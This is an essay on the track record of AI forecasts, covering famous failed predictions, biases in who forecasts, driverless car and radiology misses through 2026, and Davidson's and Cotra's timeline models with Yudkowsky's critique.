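Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five cases in detail in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. Two were philosophical arguments about what AI would be like. The other three were the Dartmouth proposal, Dreyfus's attack on the field and a set of predictions by Kurzweil. The paper also repeated the mistaken claim about experts, which Grace corrected two years later.

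"The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" (2014) found that the Dartmouth proposal would have looked very credible in 1955. Its four organizers had worked with computers or on the theory behind them. They broke the problem into parts and suggested simple models for some of those parts. Computers already did calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so there was little reason to suspect that understanding English would be much harder. One warning sign was how little memory computers had. The IBM 701, which one of the organizers had designed, had 73,728 bits. Anyone who expected AI on such a computer was assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

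Dreyfus had no background in computing and ridiculed the people who did, but much of what he said turned out to be right. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a reasonable person in 1965 would have had good reason to trust the experts over him. Muehlhauser is a little more hopeful. He guesses that if he had studied the subject for less than fifteen hours and talked mostly to optimists, he might have shared their optimism. With more than forty hours, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to skeptics such as Shannon. He cannot be sure, because he knows how the next fifty years went.

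Only the Kurzweil case has a score. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) into 172 statements. Nine volunteers judged as many as they could in random order, and counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 judgments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. Armstrong and colleagues considered this impressive because many of the predictions were specific, but they had no other forecaster's score for comparison, so it is hard to say how good 42% is. Kurzweil rated himself much higher, and in one review counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct. Armstrong and colleagues took this as a sign that he did not learn much from feedback, and recommended paying more attention to his model of steadily improving computers than to his personal judgment.

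They drew the general lessons that all the forecasters were overconfident and that explicit models did better than intuition. Five famous cases are weak evidence for either lesson, since modest predictions seldom become famous. Research on expert judgment in other fields provides stronger support. Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right. Someone who forecasts AGI may wait decades to find out. An explicit model at least shows its assumptions, so others can check some of them in the meantime.

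### Who makes forecasts, and which ones get published

Experts' forecasts may be biased toward early dates, because people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to specialize in AGI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates the possible effect by comparing forecasts from different groups. AGI researchers' median dates were about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers, whose dates were several decades earlier than those of people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists.

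These gaps are probably upper limits on selection bias, because part of the difference could have other causes. People close to the work may know of progress before others hear of it. They may also be too optimistic about their own projects, as people usually are. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* lists all three explanations, and the data cannot separate them.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early forecasts are more likely to reach the public. People who expect AI in ten years worry about it more than people who expect it in a hundred, so they write about it more. Publishers prefer surprising claims. Suppose also that ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others may not, so a reader who collects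 dates from the books may find only the early ones.

Even a careful collector of predictions can miss one side of a disagreement. Kurzweil publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation. The original database listed Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's opposing one.

AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and estimated that the combined effect of publication was less than a decade. Everyone surveyed answers the same question, so people are counted even if their opinions aren't striking. But surveys sent only to AI researchers don't correct the other bias.

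### Were there seventy years of hype?

Muehlhauser found that researchers mostly did not keep promising AGI decade after decade, which weakens the argument from past failure. After about 1973, few experts treated anything like HLMI as a medium-term prospect, even during the boom in expert systems.

He quotes Danny Hillis, who later designed parallel computers, on how the mood changed. Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974 and found it growing so fast that general intelligence seemed close. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, "the problems were looking more difficult", and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger tasks.

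The evidence for this quieter period is patchy, since Muehlhauser knew of no survey on the timing of human-level AI between 1972 and 2005. But if he is right, the famous failures came largely from one generation, whose members used similar methods and influenced one another, so the failures are closer to one large mistake than to seventy years of separate ones.

### Testing the argument from past failure

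Past forecasts of AGI were too early. That is a reason to give today's forecasts less weight, but it does not show that they are too early as well.

A worked example makes the difference clearer. Suppose that someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within twenty years, before hearing what any forecaster thinks. Suppose also that forecasters say "soon" 90% of the time when AGI really is that close, and 70% of the time when it isn't. In 100 such situations, AGI is close in 20, and forecasters say "soon" in 18 of those. It is not close in the other 80, and they say "soon" in 56 of those. Altogether they say "soon" 74 times and are right 18 times, so the chance that AGI is close, given that they say so, is

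0.20 × 0.90 / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.18 / 0.74, or about 24%.

The forecast has moved the probability from 20% to 24%, which is hardly worth the trouble of asking. The result depends on how often forecasters raise false alarms:

| How often they say "soon" when AGI is not close | Chance that AGI is close if they say "soon" | Chance if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 24% | 8% |
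| 40% | 36% | 4% |
| 10% | 69% | 3% |

In the top row, forecasters say "soon" equally often whether AGI is close or far away, so hearing it doesn't change the probability. Hearing "soon" doesn't lower the probability in any row. It would do so only if forecasters said "soon" more often when AGI was far away than when it was close. If the two rates in the example were swapped, the probability would fall to 16%, but it is hard to see why forecasters would behave that way.

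The record of failure can still change someone's mind a great deal. A person who assumed that false alarms were rare, at 10%, would have arrived at a probability of 69%, but should drop to 24% on learning that the true rate was 70%. Past failure is therefore a good argument against expecting AGI soon because experts say so, but a weak one against expecting it because of other evidence, such as measured trends in what AI can do.

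The record also helps to estimate only one of the two rates, how often forecasters raise false alarms, because every failed forecast dates from a time when AGI was not close. Nobody has yet observed what forecasters say when AGI is close, so the 90% is a guess. Muehlhauser's history suggests that the false-alarm rate also changes over time, since few experts wrongly said that AGI was near between the mid-1970s and the early 1990s.

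In his 2012 post, Armstrong made the best case for deeper distrust. He thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence if well-informed modern experts arrived at the same spread of waiting times as their mistaken predecessors, so he suspected that both groups had the same biases. He granted that the modern experts might be right anyway. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) treats the resemblance as only weak evidence that new forecasters ignore the facts. Even if they ignored the facts completely, the probability would stay at 20%, as in the top row of the table.

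### Reasons to push dates later

Moving a forecast later requires evidence that it errs toward early dates. Selection bias could cause such an error. If a median date comes from the intuitions of AGI researchers, AI Impacts' estimates would support moving it later, perhaps by as much as two decades. But AI Impacts drew those estimates from forecasts that mostly looked decades ahead, so it would make little sense to add twenty years to a forecast that AGI is three years away. The correction also applies less to a forecast from an explicit method that outsiders can check.

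Another good reason to doubt a current forecast would be that it repeats a mistake from the failed ones. Simon extrapolated from a few programs that worked on small problems, without knowing how much harder larger ones would be. We should be equally skeptical of a forecaster who does the same today. Measuring performance on progressively harder tasks at least addresses that objection, though the forecaster may still make other mistakes.

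Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which can be completed with enough labor and money, from "insight", which requires an unexpected idea. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, at least on projects they are not running themselves. Armstrong and Sotala's example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859, and they asked how anyone would estimate when it would be solved. They complained that many forecasts assumed AI would arrive once computers were fast enough, without showing that no new ideas were needed.

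If a forecast leaves out a necessary insight, its median should move later, but uncertainty about whether an insight is necessary mainly calls for a wider range of dates. Armstrong and Sotala recommended much greater uncertainty, but many people who cite the failed forecasts have taken this as advice to expect AGI later.

The most direct evidence for moving a forecast later would be a run of recent, specific forecasts in which the same people or methods predicted dates that were too early. A run of forecasts that proved too late would likewise be a reason to move dates earlier, and many of the misses since 2022 have been of this kind.

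## 2015 to 2026: driverless cars and radiology as tests of missed dates

Driverless cars are the clearest recent case of repeated forecasts that came due too early. Carmakers were predicting their own products, with engineers and large budgets already committed, and they named years. These are some of the best-known promises:

| Made | By | Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Elon Musk | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Missed |
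| 2016 | Ford | A ride-hailing service using cars with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Missed; Ford's driverless-car partner closed in 2022 |
| 2016 | BMW | A fully autonomous car in production | 2021 | Missed |
| 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Missed; its company Cruise opened to the public in 2022 and closed in 2024 |
| 2019 | Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed; a small service began in 2025, with safety monitors |

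The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of twenty such predictions by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that none had come true, even late. That result probably depends partly on his definition, because he does not call a car driverless if it can ask a remote human for help.

### What the companies delivered

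Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, leads the American market. In October 2015 one of the project's cars carried a blind man, alone, through Austin. Waymo took five more years to open driverless rides to the public, in the suburbs of Phoenix. Waymo (2023) announced in February 2023 that its cars had driven their first million miles without a human driver.

By September 2026, Waymo's robotaxi service covered 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% from a year earlier, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

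National totals are harder to find. The Last Driver License Holder's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), a blog post, lists at least 3,800 cars and gives a rough estimate of 4 million rides a month. That is probably too high, because it includes 1.4 million for the San Francisco Bay Area alone, nearly the total for all of California. A little over half the cars are in California, so if the others are equally busy, the national figure is about 2.7 million a month, or 630,000 a week. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* had extended the growth of 2023 to 2025 and projected a million rides a week by early 2026.

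Waymo's safety record is strong. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.01 crashes per million miles that caused serious injury or death. That is 95% below the rate of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent. The figures come from the company, but outsiders can recalculate them from public data. They provide little evidence of how the cars handle snow, which is rare in these cities. Quartz (2026) points out that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

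Tesla's robotaxi service is growing but is well behind Waymo's. In October 2026 Waymo was still driving seven times as far as Tesla each week nationally, according to Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026). By December Tesla's Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, were operating in Austin and Dallas. The company announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether that included miles with a human supervisor.

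### Why rare situations take so long

Ordinary driving was the easier part of the problem. What held companies back was the enormous variety of situations that each occur very seldom.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. This procedure had worked in smaller outages. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the workers fell behind, and stationary cars blocked intersections. Brooks describes another Waymo that repeatedly tried to squeeze past a delivery truck on his steep street while a nine-foot load stuck out of the back of the truck. He thinks any human driver would have understood the scene and turned around.

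To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose a car handles 1,000 kinds of situation badly, and each kind comes up once in 100 million miles. The car will meet one of them every 100,000 miles on average, which is far too often. But fixing any one kind removes only a thousandth of the failures, and after 100 million miles of driving the engineers will still not have seen about 37% of the kinds.

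Proving that the car is safe takes a lot of driving too. If serious crashes happen at random, at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). That chance drops to 5% when rm is about 3. So a company needs about 3/r miles without a serious crash before it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below r. The table starts from the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles and uses Waymo's pace in California in the third quarter of 2026, 11.1 million miles a month.

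| Serious crashes per million miles | Average distance between crashes | Crash-free miles needed | Time at 11.1 million miles a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 (human drivers) | 4.8 million miles | 14 million | About 6 weeks |
| 0.021 | 48 million miles | 143 million | 13 months |
| 0.0021 | 480 million miles | 1.4 billion | Nearly 11 years |

Verifying each tenfold improvement in safety takes ten times as much driving, and a single crash during testing raises the required mileage by more than half. Miles driven before a major software change are weaker evidence about the new version.

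Waymo's first million miles could therefore show almost nothing about serious crashes, because human drivers would cover that distance without one 81% of the time. Over the 271 million miles to June 2026, Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58. That difference is more than enough to show that the cars beat the human average, but their true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.03 serious crashes per million miles.

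Companies can avoid some of this driving. Waymo reconstructs fatal crashes and tests how its software would have responded, but these tests cover only situations that someone has thought to include. Waymo also relies on remote staff, who helped stopped cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. Hubbard found the same rate for the previous quarter. Brooks had reported a belief that cars needed help every few miles, but he may have meant requests that the state does not count as stops.

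Rare situations resemble LeCun's hidden mountains in that engineers discover many of them only after dealing with the common failures. But much of the work of handling them looks like what Armstrong and Sotala called grind, with more miles, more data and more fixes. The arithmetic also matters less where mistakes are easy to find. It matters less for programmers, who can run thousands of tests on AI-written code overnight, than for carmakers, who cannot crash thousands of cars to see what goes wrong.

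### Brooks's own predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most give a "no earlier than" year for an event. He predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and that no major city would have a service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032.

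In his latest scorecard, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks declares his 50-city prediction correct 18 months early, because Waymo would have to grow from ten cities at the end of 2026 to fifty a year later. Waymo had already passed ten by September, so the gap is smaller than he assumed. He is still very likely right, since reaching 50 cities would mean more than tripling the service in little over a year.

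The 2032 prediction has held up less well. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like what he had described, eight years ahead of his date. He did not count this as a miss because remote humans could step in, but he dropped that objection when he scored the 50-city prediction. If services with remote help count, he has one success and one large miss; if they don't, both predictions stand.

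"No earlier than" predictions are also safer than they look, because they count as correct if the event never happens. Nineteen of his are still open, including five for things he does not expect before 2050. He also scored two robot predictions for 2028 as correct ahead of time, one about helping elderly people with several physical tasks and one about carrying packages into houses, because nobody has demonstrated either convincingly.

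Brooks has sometimes been too pessimistic. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla's taxis without steering wheels were years from realistic deployment and might never arrive, but they were in service by the end of the year. His forecast for AI in general was better. He expected a widely accepted "next big thing" between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as meeting that prediction, though he admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be.

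His dates have still held up far better than the executives'. He attributes this to treating research, hype and large-scale deployment as moving at different speeds.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, because the number of US radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is a shortage.

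Those numbers show that his advice was bad, because a country that followed it would have made its own shortage worse. But the part of his forecast that had a date was about how well the software would perform, which employment figures don't measure.

Better evidence on performance came from a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, whose full results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In one group, AI software rated the risk in each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and those at highest risk got a second reading. In the other group, two radiologists read every image without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the other group, without raising more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut their reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared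 between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but they are so rare that the difference could be due to chance.

The trial compared radiologists with and without software, so it does not show that software alone outperforms a radiologist. Reading mammograms is also only part of a radiologist's work. Hinton was right that deep learning would become very good at reading some images, but five years was too short for his broader claim, and ten probably was too.

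### Capability, reliability and use

Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date a capability exists from the date many people use it. Between them is a third date, when the capability is reliable enough for the job. Forecasts about driverless cars and radiology software treated all three as one. The capability for driverless taxis existed in some form by 2015, when a driverless car crossed Austin. Evidence that the taxis were reliable built up between 2020 and 2026, and they are still not widely used. In mammography, the software was good enough to enter a trial in 2021, but researchers then had to follow the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

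Reliability is part of doing a job at human level. An AI that handles 99% of cases has not reached that level if people handle 99.99%, so the long delay in driverless cars is a fair warning to anyone who forecasts AGI from impressive demonstrations. The number of working radiologists is a much weaker warning, because it depends on demand for scans, regulation and the other work radiologists do.

### Does human and organizational change set the pace?

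In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organizations will limit the speed of AI's effects on society more than capabilities will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They think such delays could be shortened, and want researchers to ask how to make trials faster. Two of them made a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which held that adoption trails invention by decades in safety-critical uses.

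Waymo's history supports them up to a point. Even with a better safety record than human drivers, the company has to build cars, win permits and open one city at a time. But most of the promises from 2016 failed before any of that mattered, because the cars were not yet good enough.

The argument is weaker for AI research itself. An AI company can use a new model for its own experiments as soon as training ends, without persuading customers or getting a permit, and AI already appears to be speeding up that work. Capabilities could therefore advance quickly even if hospitals and city governments change slowly. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect late economic effects, but only a weak reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

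Kapoor and colleagues take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously, but they doubt that current evidence shows it is close. They see a "growing chasm" between easily verified tasks and open-ended ones, and in their first tests expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. AI research may therefore have a reliability problem too, but laboratories can look for failures by running more experiments, which is usually much faster than waiting for a rare event on the road.

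## 2020 to 2022: forecasts from base rates and computing power

The carmakers' promises failed because of problems nobody had planned for, and an AGI forecast based on a list of remaining obstacles could fail for the same reason. Two researchers at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, tried methods that don't need such a list. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, and when somebody could afford it. In 2021 Tom Davidson asked how likely an ambitious research project is to succeed in any given year. Davidson's method is simpler and assumes less about how AI works.

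### Laplace's rule

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson considered what probability a person isolated since 1956 should give to AGI by the end of 2036. Each year this imagined person learns how much labor and computing power went into AI research and that nobody has built AGI, but hears nothing about what the programs can do. Davidson defined AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This is a stricter standard than being able to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

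A natural starting point is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If someone knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days, the rule puts that chance at (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

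For AGI, the record from 1956 to 2020 is 64 years of failure. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure makes 66 observations with one success, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66, or 1.5%. The chance of getting through all sixteen years to the end of 2036 without AGI is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%.

That leaves about 20% for AGI by 2036.

In 1956, however, there was no record yet, so the same rule would have relied only on the two imaginary observations. It would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Even Simon was more cautious than that. Because the rule's initial probabilities are far too high, its estimates are still too high after 64 years without AGI.

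Laplace's rule also gives different forecasts depending on how long each trial is assumed to last, even when nothing about AI changes. With one-year trials, the chance of success in the first decade is 91%. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

### A more realistic starting point

Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose the probability of success in the first year, p. If p is 1/300, for example, the imaginary record has one success and 299 failures. Each real failure then adds one more observation, so after n failures the chance of success in the next year is

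1/(1/p + n).

Laplace's rule is the special case where p is 1/2. When we multiply the yearly chances of failure, most of the terms cancel as before, so the chance of success within the next k years is k/(1/p + n + k − 1). With p = 1/300, n = 64 and k = 16, this gives 16/379, or about 4%.

| Chance in the first year (p) | Even odds of AGI by, as seen from 1956 | Chance in 2021, after 64 failures | Chance by the end of 2036 |
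|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1957 | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 2055 | 0.61% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 2255 | 0.27% | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 2955 | 0.09% | 1% |

Because p = 1/300 already makes early success unlikely, one more failed year barely changes the forecast. It lowers the chance for the following year from 1/364 to 1/365, or from 0.2747% to 0.2740%. All 64 failures together lower the chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%, and halving it would take 300.

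Davidson concluded that, within his framework, a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 has to come from a belief, held before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. The seventy years of missed dates since then cannot be the main reason for a figure that low.

### Where the first-year probability comes from

The forecast therefore depends on p, which Davidson estimated from comparable cases. He looked at ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build, and at technologies that transformed work and society. He also considered how long notable mathematical conjectures took to resolve, according to *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

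A base rate from such cases determines p. Suppose that 10% of comparable projects succeed within their first twenty years (an invented figure). Under the formula, p is then about 1/181, which gives AGI a 6% chance of arriving by 2036. Repeating the calculation in months instead of years gives the same 6%, so choosing p this way also keeps the forecast from depending on the unit of time.

Davidson favored values between 1/1000 and 1/100, and thought values below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be hard to defend. These values depend on judgments about which past projects resemble AGI, and another forecaster could reasonably judge differently. His list for the first group had only about ten examples.

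### Counting researchers or computing power

Treating every calendar year as one equal trial may give recent years too little weight, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, with far better computers. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI, or as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Under the second of these definitions, a year in which computing power doubles contains about 70 trials, and a year in which it grows tenfold contains about 230.

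| What counts as a trial | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The figures are chances of AGI by 2036. They rise down each column because Davidson expected the number of researchers and the amount of computing power to grow quickly, so more attempts would fall before 2036. The last column excludes failures before 2000, roughly when he estimated that enough computing power to run a human brain first became affordable. The central and high figures for computing power already give half their weight to a similarly late start.

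Davidson said he set the weights for his central estimate by intuition. He gave 30% to each way of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then adjusted the weights for the failures so far. This produced an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other choices he found plausible produced chances from 1% to 18% by 2036.

### Are years really independent trials?

In Davidson's model, AI research is like repeated draws from a lottery with fixed but unknown odds. Each year has the same chance of producing AGI, and a failure matters only as evidence that the odds are poor. But real research builds on earlier work, so a year that ends without AGI but with a much better way to train neural networks should raise the chance for the next year, while Davidson's formula lowers it.

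The assumption becomes absurd if the count starts early enough. Epoch AI points out that someone who thinks people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times would have to give AGI the same chance in an ancient year as in a modern one. Davidson handled early starting dates by giving less weight to years with a smaller population or slower economic growth.

He accepted that the lottery was unrealistic but argued that it did little harm. The forecast depends on how probability is spread over the total effort AGI might require, and a forecaster could adopt the same spread without believing in a lottery. He also found that a version with several steps in a fixed order gave similar figures for 2036. He granted that this was not conclusive, since he had tried only a few alternatives.

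His defense works only for the person in isolation, who has no idea how far the research has come, and not for someone who can measure progress. Davidson listed the model's failure to use evidence of progress among its weaknesses. He noted that its forecasts for the next few years were too high because the AI of 2020 was plainly far from AGI. The same omission would make the forecasts too low once AI had come close.

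### Comparing computers with brains

Forecasters used computing power to date AGI long before Cotra. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to do the work of the retina and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave about 10 trillion (10^13) operations per second. Supercomputers had been getting faster at a steady pace, so he projected that one would reach this speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed by then, but human-level AI did not follow.

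In 2001 Kurzweil used a figure 2,000 times higher, 2 × 10^16 operations per second, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows by a factor of 2,000 in about sixteen years. Such forecasts therefore looked safe, since even a huge error in estimating the brain's computing power would move the date by only a decade or two.

A computer as powerful as a brain is of little use without the right program, though. In Filan's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra said that older forecasts tended to put AGI between 2010 and 2030 because they left out the computation needed to find that program. Modern AI finds it through training, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a neural network using an enormous quantity of data. Training takes far more computation than running the finished network for a second,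 and Cotra set out to estimate how much more.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, which she defined as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She approximated the arrival date as the date when an AI project could afford to train a single model capable of that effect.

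Cotra began with the brain, which has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each fires about once a second. If each firing is worth one to ten operations, the brain performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. Some critics expect the true number to be much higher because nerve cells may do complicated work internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer cells than synapses, so each cell would have to do a great deal to change the total. Cotra's central guess was that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's computing power, since human designs are often less efficient than natural ones, as cameras are compared with eyes.

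Cotra then estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020 by comparing it with six quantities, which she called "biological anchors". The table gives her median and weight for each, as reported in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
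| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes of experience | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The network has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
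| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six numbers were far too low.

The "horizon" is the amount of experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. They can tell immediately if the model predicts the next word, but a model that learns to run research projects might have to finish one first, so testing each change would take far more computation. Epoch AI reports that Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

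The lifetime and evolution anchors needed heavy adjustment or bold assumptions. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, performs only 10^24 in total. Cotra raised this to 10^28, partly because human designs are less efficient and partly because the lower figure implied that existing AI systems should already have had a good chance of being transformative. For evolution, she assumed that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a tiny worm and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against treating this anchor as an upper limit, as some readers did, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which the animals evolved.

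The last step was to work out when somebody could afford the training. Cotra projected three trends:

- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.
- The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million.
- After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country.

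Together, these trends multiply effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, by about 2.5 each year. A rough version of her calculation starts from GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, which took about 10^23 operations to train. Reaching 10^35, near the middle of her range, requires growth by a factor of 10^12. At 2.5 times a year, that takes about thirty years, until around 2050.

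Cotra's full model gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. Her estimates of the computation needed covered about 22 powers of ten. When she posted the work as *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky called her model the best available way to estimate the date, but less trustworthy than a model of how COVID-19 spreads.

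In 2022, Cotra moved her own forecast earlier in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. In 2020 she had given transformative AI a 15% chance by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. She now gave it a 35% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2040. Her most important reason was that AI might be transformative before it could do most remote work. If it could automate most AI research, better AI would soon follow and could do the rest. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and deep learning had kept improving when it might have stalled. She suspected that she was still moving too slowly, because a large change would make her earlier view look unreasonable. But she also noticed that most of her friends expected AI soon and that she rarely heard from people who thought her dates too early.

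### Does the brain tell us anything about the date?

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, attacked brain-based forecasts from Moravec's to Cotra's. He observed that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy differently. He argued that their use of computation differs just as much, so the brain's total computation is nearly useless for estimating how much an AI will need.

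Yudkowsky thought the date depended on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph, and Moravec, who had graphed it well, still got the date wrong because the other two were unknown. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated the mistake with more elaborate arithmetic. He also cited "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that forecasters always put AGI thirty years away, which Cotra's median fit almost exactly.

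Yudkowsky thought Cotra's dates were too late because he expected researchers to find methods that needed less computing power than the one she had assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute by the blogger Scott Alexander, notes that Yudkowsky had accepted even odds on 2030 in a bet, though not entirely seriously.

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* defends the model as a loose upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. He argues that if training a giant network would produce it, somebody will probably have built it, that way or a cheaper way, by the time somebody can afford the training. New methods, on this view, could only make it arrive sooner. He made the same case in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Cotra's report had also allowed for other routes to AI, but she treated her median as a central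 estimate because obstacles besides computing power, such as a shortage of data, could cause delays.

Karnofsky was less impressed by Platt's law. He thought past forecasts did not follow it closely, and people drew very different conclusions from Cotra's report. His own median was forty years away, while other readers of the report gave fifteen years or less. He even defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. Most people at the time thought it was nowhere in sight, so the forecast would look impressive if it turned out to be off by only a few decades.

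The reply answers part of the objection. An upper limit is useful to someone who thinks AGI is centuries away, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 2030 and 2050, and most readers remembered the median rather than the limit. The limit also holds only if a large enough network would work. Yudkowsky doubted this, and guessed that scaling up GPT-3's design would stop helping at a size not far beyond GPT-3's.

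### How the forecasts look from 2026

If 2026 ends without AGI, Davidson's formula with p = 1/300 will give a 1/370 chance of AGI in 2027 and a 2.6% chance in the ten years to 2036. In 2020 it gave a 4% chance for the period to 2036. The forecast has fallen despite six years of rapid progress because the only new information about AI that the formula uses is that AGI has not arrived.

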